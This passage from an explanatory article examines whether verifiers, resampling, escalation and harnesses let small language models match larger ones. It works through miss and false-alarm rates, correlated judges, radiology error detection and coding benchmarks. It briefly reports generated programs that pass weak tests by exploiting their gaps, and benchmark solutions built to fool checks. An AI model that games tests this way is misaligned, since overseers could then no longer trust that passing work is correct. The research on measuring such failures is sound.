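The result is close, and a slightly better check would reverse it. With a miss rate of 17% instead of 20%, resampling reaches 90%.

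If the gate compares a judge's score with a threshold, raising the threshold can also help. Under resampling, a false alarm usually just leads to another draw, so a high false alarm rate is tolerable if the miss rate is low. Suppose a stricter threshold rejects 40% of right answers but accepts only 5% of wrong ones. The pipeline then reaches 95.2% accuracy, well above the large model, with an average of 2.6 draws per case.

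Not every judge has such a threshold. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that as the threshold rises and the system needs more draws, accuracy on a single question usually levels off at a limit. This limit depends on how well the judge's very highest scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper also proves that results with few draws do not reveal the limit, because a lenient threshold tests only how the judge treats clearly bad answers. In one of its experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered a grade-school math problem with different verifiers, whose gains were similar at first and then diverged. A pilot with two or three draws per case is therefore a poor guide to accuracy with a hundred.

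These calculations also assume that the gate's errors are independent from one draw to the next. If the gate rejects every right answer to a particular case, perhaps because the right answer looks unusual, resampling will end with a wrong answer or no answer.

When the number of draws is limited, their order matters too. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) proved in *More Bang for the Buck* that the best way to spread a fixed number of independent attempts over many problems is to give every unsolved problem one attempt before any gets another. Suppose the example pipeline can make 120 draws for its 100 cases. If it finishes each case before starting the next, it delivers about 69 right answers. If it cycles through the unsolved cases instead, it delivers about 73, and slightly fewer wrong answers. The proof also covers imperfect checks, as long as the false alarm rate and the miss rate add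 up to less than 100%, meaning the check is better than chance.

### Sending the rejected cases to the large model

The other way to fill the gap is to escalate the rejected cases to the large model. These cases are harder than average, so suppose it gets 80% of them right instead of its usual 90%. Per 100 cases, it adds 24.8 right answers to the small model's 63. The total is 87.8%, again below the 90% that the large model achieves alone.

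The combination does worse even though 91.3% of the small model's accepted answers are right, because the accepted cases are mostly easy and the large model also does better on them than it does overall. The large model gets 90 cases right in total and 24.8 of the rejected ones, so it must get 65.2 of the 69 accepted ones, or 94.5%. Escalation beats the large model only if the small model's accepted answers are more accurate than the large model's answers to the same cases. Comparing them with the large model's overall accuracy makes the small model look better than it is.

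Escalation saves work here: the large model answers 31 cases instead of 100, and the pipeline gets about two fewer right. The saving shrinks if the check is expensive or rejects too many answers. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had a seven-billion-parameter model solve difficult math problems, and it got 39% of them wrong. GPT-4.1, as the verifier, missed only about 5% of these errors, but it rejected 46% of all answers, which implies a false alarm rate of about 15%. With escalation, an expensive model would have to check every draft and then answer nearly half of the problems.

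Escalation to an expert also has a limit. If a doctor who never made a mistake took over the 31 rejected cases, 94 of the 100 answers would be right, because the gate had already accepted six wrong ones. In general, escalation cannot raise accuracy above 1 − (1 − *p*)*m*.

### The same check on the large model

So far only the small model has had a check. If the large model's answers go through a gate with the same rates, the gate accepts 83% of them, and 97.6% of those accepted are correct (0.81 / 0.83). The gate multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by 4.5 for both models, so it doesn't change which model is more accurate.

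The small model could catch up only if the check caught a larger share of the small model's errors than of the large model's. There is some reason to expect this, since Rajput and colleagues found that a fixed verifier missed more of the errors of stronger models. But even if the large model's errors are subtler and the check misses 40% of them rather than 20%, its accepted answers are still 95.3% accurate, at 85% coverage. For the two models to tie at 91.3%, the check would have to miss 77% of the large model's errors while missing only 20% of the small model's.

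Counting the harm from wrong answers does not help the small model either. Even with the 40% miss rate, the large model scores 81 − 4*c*, which is higher than the small model's 63 − 6*c* however harmful a wrong answer is.

### When no amount of resampling closes the gap

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, turned this reasoning into a general condition. Suppose a weak model resamples every case until an answer passes the check. If the share of right answers among those that pass is lower than the strong model's accuracy with a single answer, the weak model cannot catch up, even with unlimited computing. More draws produce more accepted answers but do not make each one more likely to be right. In the example, 88.7% of the small model's accepted answers are right, which is below the large model's 90% accuracy, so more resampling cannot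 close the gap.

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often this happens on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem comes with a few tests written by people. Other researchers had published extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the check and the extended tests to decide whether a program was actually correct. They collected at least 200 programs per problem for most models on HumanEval+, and 50 per problem on MBPP+.

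One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, and failed the extended ones.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear. For several models, no amount of resampling could match a single answer from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak models understand the problems less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. That may be true, but the formula alone predicts much of the pattern, because lowering *p* while keeping *m* the same raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

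They then asked how many attempts are best when a wrong program does harm. A right program counted as 1, a problem with no passing program as 0, and a wrong program that passed as a loss of up to 8. When the loss was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. Across the settings, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero when the loss was high enough.

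A simplified model in the paper, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, shows why. 87% of programs are right on the 58% of problems that are easy, and 13% are right on the 42% that are hard. The tests catch 75% of wrong programs and never reject a right one. On the first attempt, the system delivers a right program for 56% of the problems and a wrong one for 11%. Mostly hard problems are left by the third attempt, which adds right programs for 2.8% of all problems and wrong ones for 3.9%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one, and if it does about five times as much, the system should not try at all.

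Many more attempts were worthwhile for the Code Llama and Command models when the loss was small, because their share of wrong programs rose only slowly with more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed from the others.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't measure the gap between today's small and large models. The condition applies to any model and any task, as long as the check accepts some wrong answers and the system returns the first answer that passes. The conclusion that later attempts are worth less also assumes that cases differ in difficulty. The study's tests were better than many pipelines can expect, since developers rarely have human-written tests for a new problem.

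A more recent experiment suggests that when the check is weak (*m* is high), training the model to raise *p* achieves more than filtering its answers. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) gave the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B competitive programming problems and built artificial verifiers that reject 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. They compared filtering the model's programs with these verifiers to having the model first write and train on practice problems related to the target problem. Training did better with every verifier, and its lead grew as the verifier became weaker. Without any verifier, it raised accuracy by 35 percentage points. Training did not help when the model almost never found a right answer to begin with, and it requires a separate round for each problem.

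### Two checks that make the same mistakes

If one check is too weak, one remedy is to add a second and accept only answers that pass both. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and the two make mistakes independently, a wrong answer passes both 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and the accuracy of the small model's accepted answers rises from 91.3% to 97.9%.

When the checks tend to miss the same errors, the probability that both miss one is

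*m*² + *ρ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

*ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the checks' verdicts on wrong answers. It is 0 if the checks are independent and 1 if they always agree. The table uses the same correlation for right answers.

| Correlation | Errors that both checks miss | Accepted accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 97.9% | 57.9% |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 95.1% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 91.3% | 69.0% |

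If the two checks' misses have a correlation of 0.39, the second check misses 51% of the errors that got past the first, compared with 20% of all errors.

The value of 0.39 is the average correlation between two judges' errors in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By a standard formula, *k* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent votes. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

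Even when all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were right only 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if they had been independent. A verdict counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The sample deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so the judges' errors may be less correlated on questions with clear answers.

*Maestro Order* (2026) shows how much the benefit of checking depends on the checks being independent. In its simulation, three strong checks raise a model's accuracy from 55% to 99.8%, because each multiplies the odds of a right answer by eight. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated the effect of correlation between checks. In one of his examples, the generator is right half the time, each check misses 30% of errors and rejects no right answers, and the correlation is 0.3. Five checks would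 give 99.8% accuracy if they were independent, but with this correlation they give 95.3%. The correlated system makes 20 times as many mistakes as one with independent checks, and with ten checks about 3,000 times as many.

Han also derived a ceiling on accuracy. If all checks of a certain kind miss the same errors, adding more checks of that kind cannot remove those errors. If they miss 10% of the small model's errors in this way, accuracy cannot rise above 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or 95.9%, however many such checks the pipeline has.

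Extra checks can even lower accuracy if wrong answers that every check accepts are more common than right answers that every check accepts. In another of Han's examples, accuracy peaks at 78.7% with five checks and falls to 62.3% with twenty. Han has tested the theory only on simulated data, but he gives a simple way to measure the correlation in a real pipeline by running the check twice on each of a set of the generator's own wrong answers and counting how often it accepts both times.

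A single check can also share errors with the generator. Suppose a judge answers a multiple-choice question itself and accepts the generator's answer if the two match, so it misses an error only if it makes the same one. Suppose also that the judge is wrong on 10% of the questions that the small model gets right and on 40% of those that the small model gets wrong. With three wrong options, two wrong answers would match by chance a third of the time, so the judge would miss 13% of the errors, and 94.0% of the accepted answers would be correct. But in one data set in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time. At that rate, the judge would miss 24% of the errors, and 89.7% of the accepted answers would be correct, just below the accuracy of the unchecked large model.

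Han advises adding a different kind of check, such as a tool or an outside source, instead of more checks of the same kind. Average correlations can understate the value of this. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that these averages are not designed to detect a check that helps on only a small group of cases, such as those where a panel of judges is almost evenly split.

### What a harness can add to a fixed model

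All these formulas take the generator's accuracy on a case as given. A harness can also break a problem into pieces, so the model only has to answer questions it can handle. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) proved that this can let a simple model solve a problem that much larger models cannot solve in a single pass.

Their problem is to determine whether a map of points joined by one-way links contains a route from the start to the goal. The model in the harness only answers whether there is a link from one given point to another. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached and queries the model about links from each of them until it finds the goal or runs out of points. For a map with *N* points, this takes at most *N*² queries and memory proportional to *N*.

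Without the harness, a model has to read the whole map and answer directly. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a fixed number of layers. Earlier work had shown that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, circuits of fixed depth can do anything a transformer can do in one pass. The problems these circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Route-finding belongs to a class called NL, the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it always guesses the right next step. It is among the hardest problems in NL, so fixed-depth circuits that solved it could solve every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that fixed-depth circuits cannot do this, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can find routes on all maps, even if it gets much wider as the maps grow.

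Letting the model reason briefly in writing does not change this. If the length of the reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the map's size, there are few enough possible texts for a circuit to test them all in parallel. Much longer reasoning can escape the limit, though, and current models often write thousands of words before answering.

A second result, from *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026), concerns models that read their input once and have a fixed amount of memory. A model with *B* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*B* states. For one family of problems, such a model needs at least 2^*n* states to handle inputs of size *n*, so its memory has to grow with the input. With an external tape to write on, one small fixed model can solve these problems at every size.

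Both proofs show that a harness can replace scale, but neither is about checking. The route-finding harness provides a search procedure and a memory but never tests whether an answer is right. It relies on the model to answer every question about a link correctly. On a map with 100 points, the search may ask 10,000 questions, and a model that is right 99.9% of the time would get about ten wrong. One false link can produce a route that does not exist. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes a similar danger in systems that check an answer while the model is still writing it, where small errors by the verifier can build up into complete failure.

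Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to do without its harness. Their harness for competition mathematics had Qwen3-1.7B write many solutions and then combine them in stages, without a verifier. With 85 calls per problem, it solved 43.6%. The researchers then trained the same model on transcripts from the harness to imitate the whole process in one pass. Its accuracy levelled off at about 36%, and neither more adjustable weights nor a different mix of training data closed the gap. A four-billion-parameter model trained in the same way outperformed its teacher, although the comparisons of training methods used a smaller harness with only four calls.

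## Measurements of how well verifiers catch errors

The worked examples above used an invented gate that catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Researchers have measured both rates for many real verifiers, but they give the rates opposite names depending on whether "positive" means the verifier accepted an answer or found an error.

| What counts as positive | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
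|---|---|---|
| An accepted answer (most studies of model judges) | True negative rate | False negative rate |
| A detected error (most medical studies) | Sensitivity or recall | False positive rate |

Some studies report only balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. A verifier that guesses at random scores about 50%.

### Which mistakes a model judge catches

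In *Variation in Verification*, researchers from Salesforce and two universities had 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, check one another's answers. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language, drawn from 12 benchmarks. Each model first answered every question 64 times, which let the researchers measure the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Each model then acted as a verifier. Without seeing the answer key, it read eight answers one model had given to a question, half of them correct where possible, and wrote out its reasoning and then a verdict on each.

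Question difficulty mainly affected false alarms. Verifiers accepted a larger share of right answers as questions became easier, while their catch rate showed no consistent trend. A verifier tends to solve the problem itself and compare the results, and its own solution is often wrong on a hard problem. Mistakes of this kind appeared in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems. The examples in the last section used one false alarm rate for all cases. If the rate were higher for hard cases, a gate would withhold even more of them.

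The generator's ability mainly affected the catch rate. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors that Llama 3.1 8B made in mathematics, but only 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible mistakes, whereas a strong model is more likely to overlook something early, such as one of the possible cases, and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

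This difference favours the small model. Suppose again that a small model is right 70% of the time and a large one 90%, and that the gate rejects 10% of right answers. If the gate catches 68% of the small model's errors and 17% of the large one's, 86.8% of the small model's accepted answers are right, compared with 90.7% of the large model's. The gate narrows the large model's lead from 20 points to about four.

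The study's best-known result follows the same pattern. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of both, the smaller model still trailed, but the gap shrank by 75.7%, to 2.5 points. This is an equal-checks comparison because both generators had the same verifier. The filtered scores are the average share of correct answers among those GPT-4o accepted. Where it rejected all 64 answers to a problem, the researchers counted all of them. Across all the problems in a subject, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong model.

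A more capable verifier helped most on questions of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. On easy ones, the largest improvements came from verifiers that could already solve about 90% of them. GPT-4o therefore had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B on very hard or very easy problems, or when the generator was strong. But neither verifier helped much in those cases, where filtering raised accuracy by at most ten points.

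*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports the same pattern for newer and larger generators. It compares three models of seven or eight billion parameters with four far larger ones, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. Three model judges rated the seven models' answers on five benchmarks. The judges generally had more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones when the generator was more accurate, and most of the difference came from their ratings of wrong answers.

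### Does the verifier have to be large?

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models check written proofs of olympiad problems and compared the results with grades from human experts. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four smaller models raised false alarms about as often as the two large ones, but their miss rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, and misses harm accepted accuracy more than false alarms do.

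The researchers read the cases in which a verifier accepted a flawed proof and found two common failures. Sometimes the verifier repeated the faulty argument and accepted it, and sometimes it supplied a missing step and treated it as part of the proof. These failures occurred in all the models, but better instructions prevented many of them. One of these instructions was to repair the proof first and reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

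The team then built a verifier that calls the same model 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls approve it. This raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs, above the large models' scores. The result suggests that a small verifier can be enough with good prompts. However, the large models had only one call per proof, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would do with the same method. The search for good prompts also relied on Claude Code, an agent that runs on Anthropic's large models.

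A checking program can replace the model judge altogether, but a person or model has to write it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check an agent's work on 222 tasks, such as changing a booking or repairing code. The study ran each program on several valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the check. The programs caught 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. Programs by the highest-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, caught 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones.

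In the records that the team analysed in detail, about nine in ten false alarms came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. For a banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the task allowed. Its program rejected all nine valid solutions because each used that query. A program that rejects every solution has a perfect catch rate, but a pipeline that resamples until an answer passes would never finish. Yin and colleagues recommend testing every program on a correct solution and on other solutions that the task permits.

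### Checking one's own answers and those of relatives

A pipeline that chooses among samples needs the generator to produce a right answer and the verifier to pick it. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain measured these steps separately on 86 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number. Two models each wrote eight solutions per problem and then selected one. GPT-5.4-mini had a right answer among its eight on 47 problems (54.7%) but selected a right one on only 36 (41.9%). It achieved 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, and Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved 43%. Taking the most common answer also fell short of perfect selection.

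Jain then tried verifiers from another model family. A verifier stronger than the generator raised the score by 3.5 points compared with self-selection, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. Jain concludes that an outside verifier helps only if it is at least as capable as the generator. If so, small generators have an advantage, since more models are capable enough to check them. But on 86 problems, the differences are three more solved and two fewer, which are too few to establish a rule. Jain also reports that the stronger generator lost more through poor selection, but with only two models this could easily be a coincidence.

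*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as verifiers on nine benchmarks. The models checked their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. The study measured the gain from checking as the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepted minus the generator's original accuracy. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier and generator came from different families.

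Verifiers that were better at solving the problems missed more errors in their own answers and those of other models in their family, but slightly fewer in answers from other families. Lu and colleagues suspect that a second self-check finds little in recent models' answers because these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

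The results may also explain part of the fall in the catch rate from 68% to 17% in *Variation in Verification*, where the verifier was a Qwen model and the strong generator whose errors it missed was a newer Qwen model. The shared model family cannot be the whole explanation, because the catch rate also fell with nearly every other verifier.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, checking helped more on mathematics and logic than on other tasks. It may therefore help less in medicine and law, where many answers depend on knowing a fact that reasoning can't supply.

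### How often different models make the same mistake

A verifier from another model family is only useful if it fails on different cases from the model it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters judge the same true and false statements. On average, a pair of models both accepted 13.3% of the false statements. The figure fell to 9.1% when simple classifiers, called probes, read each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. It fell only because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were just as correlated as those in the written answers.

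Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false statements that both models accepted changed little, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two models can share fewer errors either because their mistakes differ or because they make fewer mistakes, and a less accurate partner from another family can cancel the benefit of diversity. The share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so whether the models came from different families was a poor guide to which pairs would work well.

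Differences in the tasks may explain why this result seems to contradict the gains that Lu and colleagues found across model families. Lu's verifiers read solutions that another model had written, and a related model may accept the same faulty reasoning. Gorbett and colleagues used statements that neither model had written, and they note that errors may be more closely related when one model judges another's text. Lu's design is closer to a real pipeline. Together, the studies are a reason to test a proposed verifier on the generator's own mistakes rather than assume it will catch them because another company made it.

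Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that needs no answer key. The tester gives each model a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If two models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because this looks the same as a correct judgement. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the test exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that the models shared in their written answers.

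Larger groups of models miss the same problems more often than the correlations between pairs suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. With so few problems, the true share could be from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a problem that every model got wrong. All the models in the pool also missed the same 12.7% of graduate-level science questions asked without answer options.

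These shares limit the accuracy of any system that returns one of the models' answers, whether it votes, picks a model for each question or escalates from a cheap model to an expensive one. The limit doesn't apply when a person takes over a rejected case or a tool supplies new information.

In practice, systems often stay well below their ceiling. Chen tried four methods of predicting which of 15 models would answer a question correctly, and none did meaningfully better than always using the best model. The 15-model vote in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also fell short of its ceiling and did worse than the best single model.

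Judges on a panel also make the same mistakes as one another. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item on average. The majority verdict was less accurate than the best single judge on two of three data sets, by 6.5 and 2.5 points, and tied with it on the third. Giving more weight to the better judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

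### Errors in medical records and radiology reports

Hospitals keep a record of corrections to radiology reports, so researchers can test verifiers on doctors' real mistakes. For *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 1,363 such reports from one hospital and gave most of them to eight models. The table shows the catch rates of five models on 1,431 errors. The total includes a small group of other errors.

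| Model | Omission | Addition | Wrong meaning | Wrong location | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 81% | 86% | 96% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 78% | 81% | 96% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 66% | 90% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 47% | 54% | 87% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 56% | 85% | 65% |

Every model was good at catching wrong locations, such as a finding on the left that the report later places on the right. The models differed most on additions and wrong meanings. The two DeepSeek models differed by 22 points but have the same number of parameters, so size does not explain the difference. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and it was the slowest of the eight models, taking 17 hours for the whole set.

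Zhou and colleagues excluded reports whose errors only a second look at the images could confirm, so the remaining omissions were ones that a reader could notice in the text. This may explain why the catch rate for omissions was high, while model judges did little better than chance at noticing missing facts in clinical notes. A fact missing from a note, such as a drug, may appear only in the transcript of the visit.

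The team also compared the two best models with eight people on 200 reports, half of which contained errors.

| Reader | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 4% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Non-radiologists | 66% | 13% |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 17% |

The models caught about as many errors as the radiologists, with slightly more false alarms. With only 100 error-free reports, differences of a few points in the last column could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to suggest possible errors when they prepared the answer key. A senior radiologist made the final decision on each suggestion, but may have missed errors that the model also missed.

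Errors in medical judgement are harder to catch. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Train-Time and Test-Time Computation in Large Language Models*, tested eight models on 587 medical records, about half of which contained a deliberately inserted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. A model had to identify the faulty sentence and the type of error, or recognise that the record was correct. OpenAI's o1 succeeded on 62.9% of the records and GPT-4 on 47.7%.

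Results varied widely by type of error. When DeepSeek-R1 flagged a diagnosis as wrong, it was correct 90% of the time. For errors in patient management, meaning what the doctor should do next, even the best model's flags were correct only half the time. A reader can spot a contradiction between left and right from the text alone, but has to know the correct next step to recognize a wrong one.

Cai and colleagues also used a statistical formula to combine several models, and the combination reached 69.0%. They compare this with GPT-4's 47.7%, but it is only six points higher than o1's score. For treatment errors, the combination did no better than chance at distinguishing faulty records from correct ones.

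### From balanced tests to real reports

About half of the records in such tests contain an error, but very few hospital records do. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this difference by looking for reports that confuse left and right, a mistake that can lead to surgery on the wrong side. Among 10,000 real X-ray reports from three hospital branches, 1.2% had such an error. The rate was 1.47% for reports that combined several examinations.

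On an artificial test set in which half of the reports had an error, 97.9% of GPT-4o's flags were correct. On 1,804 real reports from a branch that the researchers had kept for testing, only 21.9% of its flags were correct. The paper's figures imply that GPT-4o caught 16 of the 18 errors there and flagged 57 reports that had no error.

GPT-4o did not perform much worse on the real reports than on the artificial set. Its catch rate was 89%, compared with 95%, and its false alarm rate was about 3%, compared with about 2%. Even with the rates from the artificial set, only about 32% of its flags on the real reports would have been correct. Most of the fall in the share of correct flags therefore comes from errors being rarer in the real reports, and the rest from those reports being harder to check.

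The same arithmetic applies to any verifier. Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, tested four models on several kinds of error. GPT-4o caught 88%, GPT-4 83%, Llama 3 70B 79% and Mixtral 8x22B 73%. The table shows what would happen if a verifier with an 88% detection rate and an assumed 5% false alarm rate read 10,000 reports.

| Share of reports with an error | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
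|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,400 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 880 | 450 | 66% |
| 4% | 352 | 480 | 42% |
| 1.47% | 129 | 493 | 21% |

In the last row, the check catches 129 of 147 errors, and only 0.2% of the reports that pass contain one. But someone has to read 622 flagged reports to find those 129. Catching every error would raise the share of flagged reports that contain one only from 21% to 23%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1.3% would raise it to half. The miss rate has the larger effect on the accuracy of accepted answers, but when errors are rare, the false alarm rate determines how much work the check creates.

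This also matters when choosing a generator. If a gate catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, 77% of its rejections are justified when the generator is right 70% of the time, but only 7% are when the generator is right 99% of the time. With a better generator, a larger share of the escalation budget is therefore spent on answers that were already right.

The error rate depends on what counts as an error. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, put the rate for radiology reports at 3% to 5%. For a test of the checking program *RadCLARE*, radiologists marked 506 errors in 1,000 reports, and the program caught 437 of them (86%). A hospital therefore has to measure its own error rate, using its own definition, before it can predict how many flags will point to real errors.

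Artificial errors can also be easier to catch than those a model makes. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can recognise invented references to scientific papers. Two models caught 87% to 94% of the fakes that the researchers made by altering real references, but only 72% to 73% of those that GPT-5.1 wrote. The second range is the relevant one for a pipeline that checks a model's output.

### Reducing the false alarms

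Weng and colleagues reduced false alarms by using GPT-4o only to extract the body parts and sides mentioned in each report. Hand-written rules then compared these with the doctor's order. The combination caught 16 of the 18 errors in the real reports, the same number as before, while false flags fell from 57 to seven. About 70% of its flags were correct. The rules took expert work to write, and they find only errors in body part or side.

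Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tried a more general approach on 1,000 radiology reports with no artificial errors. They compared three systems:

- The first gave the whole report to OpenAI's o3, which looked for errors and ruled out false alarms in one step.
- The second had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, extract the findings and conclusions before o3 read them.
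- The third kept this extraction but split o3's work into two calls, one that listed possible errors and one that re-examined them.

| System | Reports flagged | Real errors found | Share of flags that are real | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 192 | 12 | 6.3% | $9.72 |
| Extract, then detect | 164 | 13 | 7.9% | $6.85 |
| Extract, detect, verify | 88 | 14 | 15.9% | $5.57 |

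The full pipeline more than halved the number of reports that a radiologist had to review and found slightly more errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that it would save about $497 per 1,000 reports if each review takes a minute, with nearly all of the saving in radiologists' time. The saving may be smaller in practice, because the false alarms that remain are harder to dismiss. In a sample of 30 false alarms, about half were triggered by clinically equivalent wording, and most of the others by a supposed contradiction that the report did not support.

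The catch rate is unknown because doctors reviewed only the flagged reports, which leaves out any errors that all three systems missed. The counts of real errors are also too small to show that any system found more than another.

The team then ran the full pipeline with o4-mini, a cheaper model, in place of o3. It found 12 errors, and 8.1% of its flags were real. That rate is slightly better than o3's in one step, although the difference is within the margin of error. It is about half of the 15.9% that o3 reached with the same pipeline.

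## Experiments on mathematics, code and command-line tasks

A program can grade the final result in harder mathematics and in programming, as it can in grade-school arithmetic, so these fields give the clearest tests of whether checking can replace scale. Coding benchmarks run the model's code against hidden tests.

In many of these tasks, the model can also check its work as it goes by recomputing a sum, running its program or comparing two outputs. These checks must be separate from the final grading. A pipeline that could run the hidden tests and resample until they passed would solve every problem its model ever gets right, but a hospital or law firm has no such tests.

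Automatic grading can also be wrong. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands on a computer, needed repairs to 19 tasks in version 4.0. Its developers corrected faults in instructions, task environments and grading programs that users had reported or the team had found in its own runs. A lead of one or two tasks may therefore be due to the grader.

### A small model that checks its own arithmetic

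In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) cite earlier work in which a three-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter one on mathematics benchmarks. Such systems usually relied on a verifier with at least seven billion parameters. Kang and colleagues asked whether the verifier could be small too.

Their main generator was Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and their main test was MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model writes up to 64 solutions to each problem and then checks them in two steps. First, it writes a short program that repeats the solution's calculations. An interpreter runs the program, and the pipeline discards the solution if the results disagree. Next, a version of the same model scores the reasoning in the solutions that are left. Each solution therefore receives the score

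*f* × *r*

where *f* is 1 if the solution passes the tool check and 0 if it fails, and *r* is the score for its reasoning. The pipeline adds up the scores of all solutions that end in the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

The one-billion-parameter model outperformed a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B when it used both steps, but it needed all 64 solutions to reach that level with the reasoning score alone. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters needed 16 solutions to match one with 1.5 billion.

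Both experiments compare a small model with checking to a larger model without it, and the small models also used more computation. Generating 64 solutions with a one-billion-parameter model takes about eight times as much computation as generating one with an eight-billion-parameter model, not counting the checking. For the two Qwen models, the ratio is about five.

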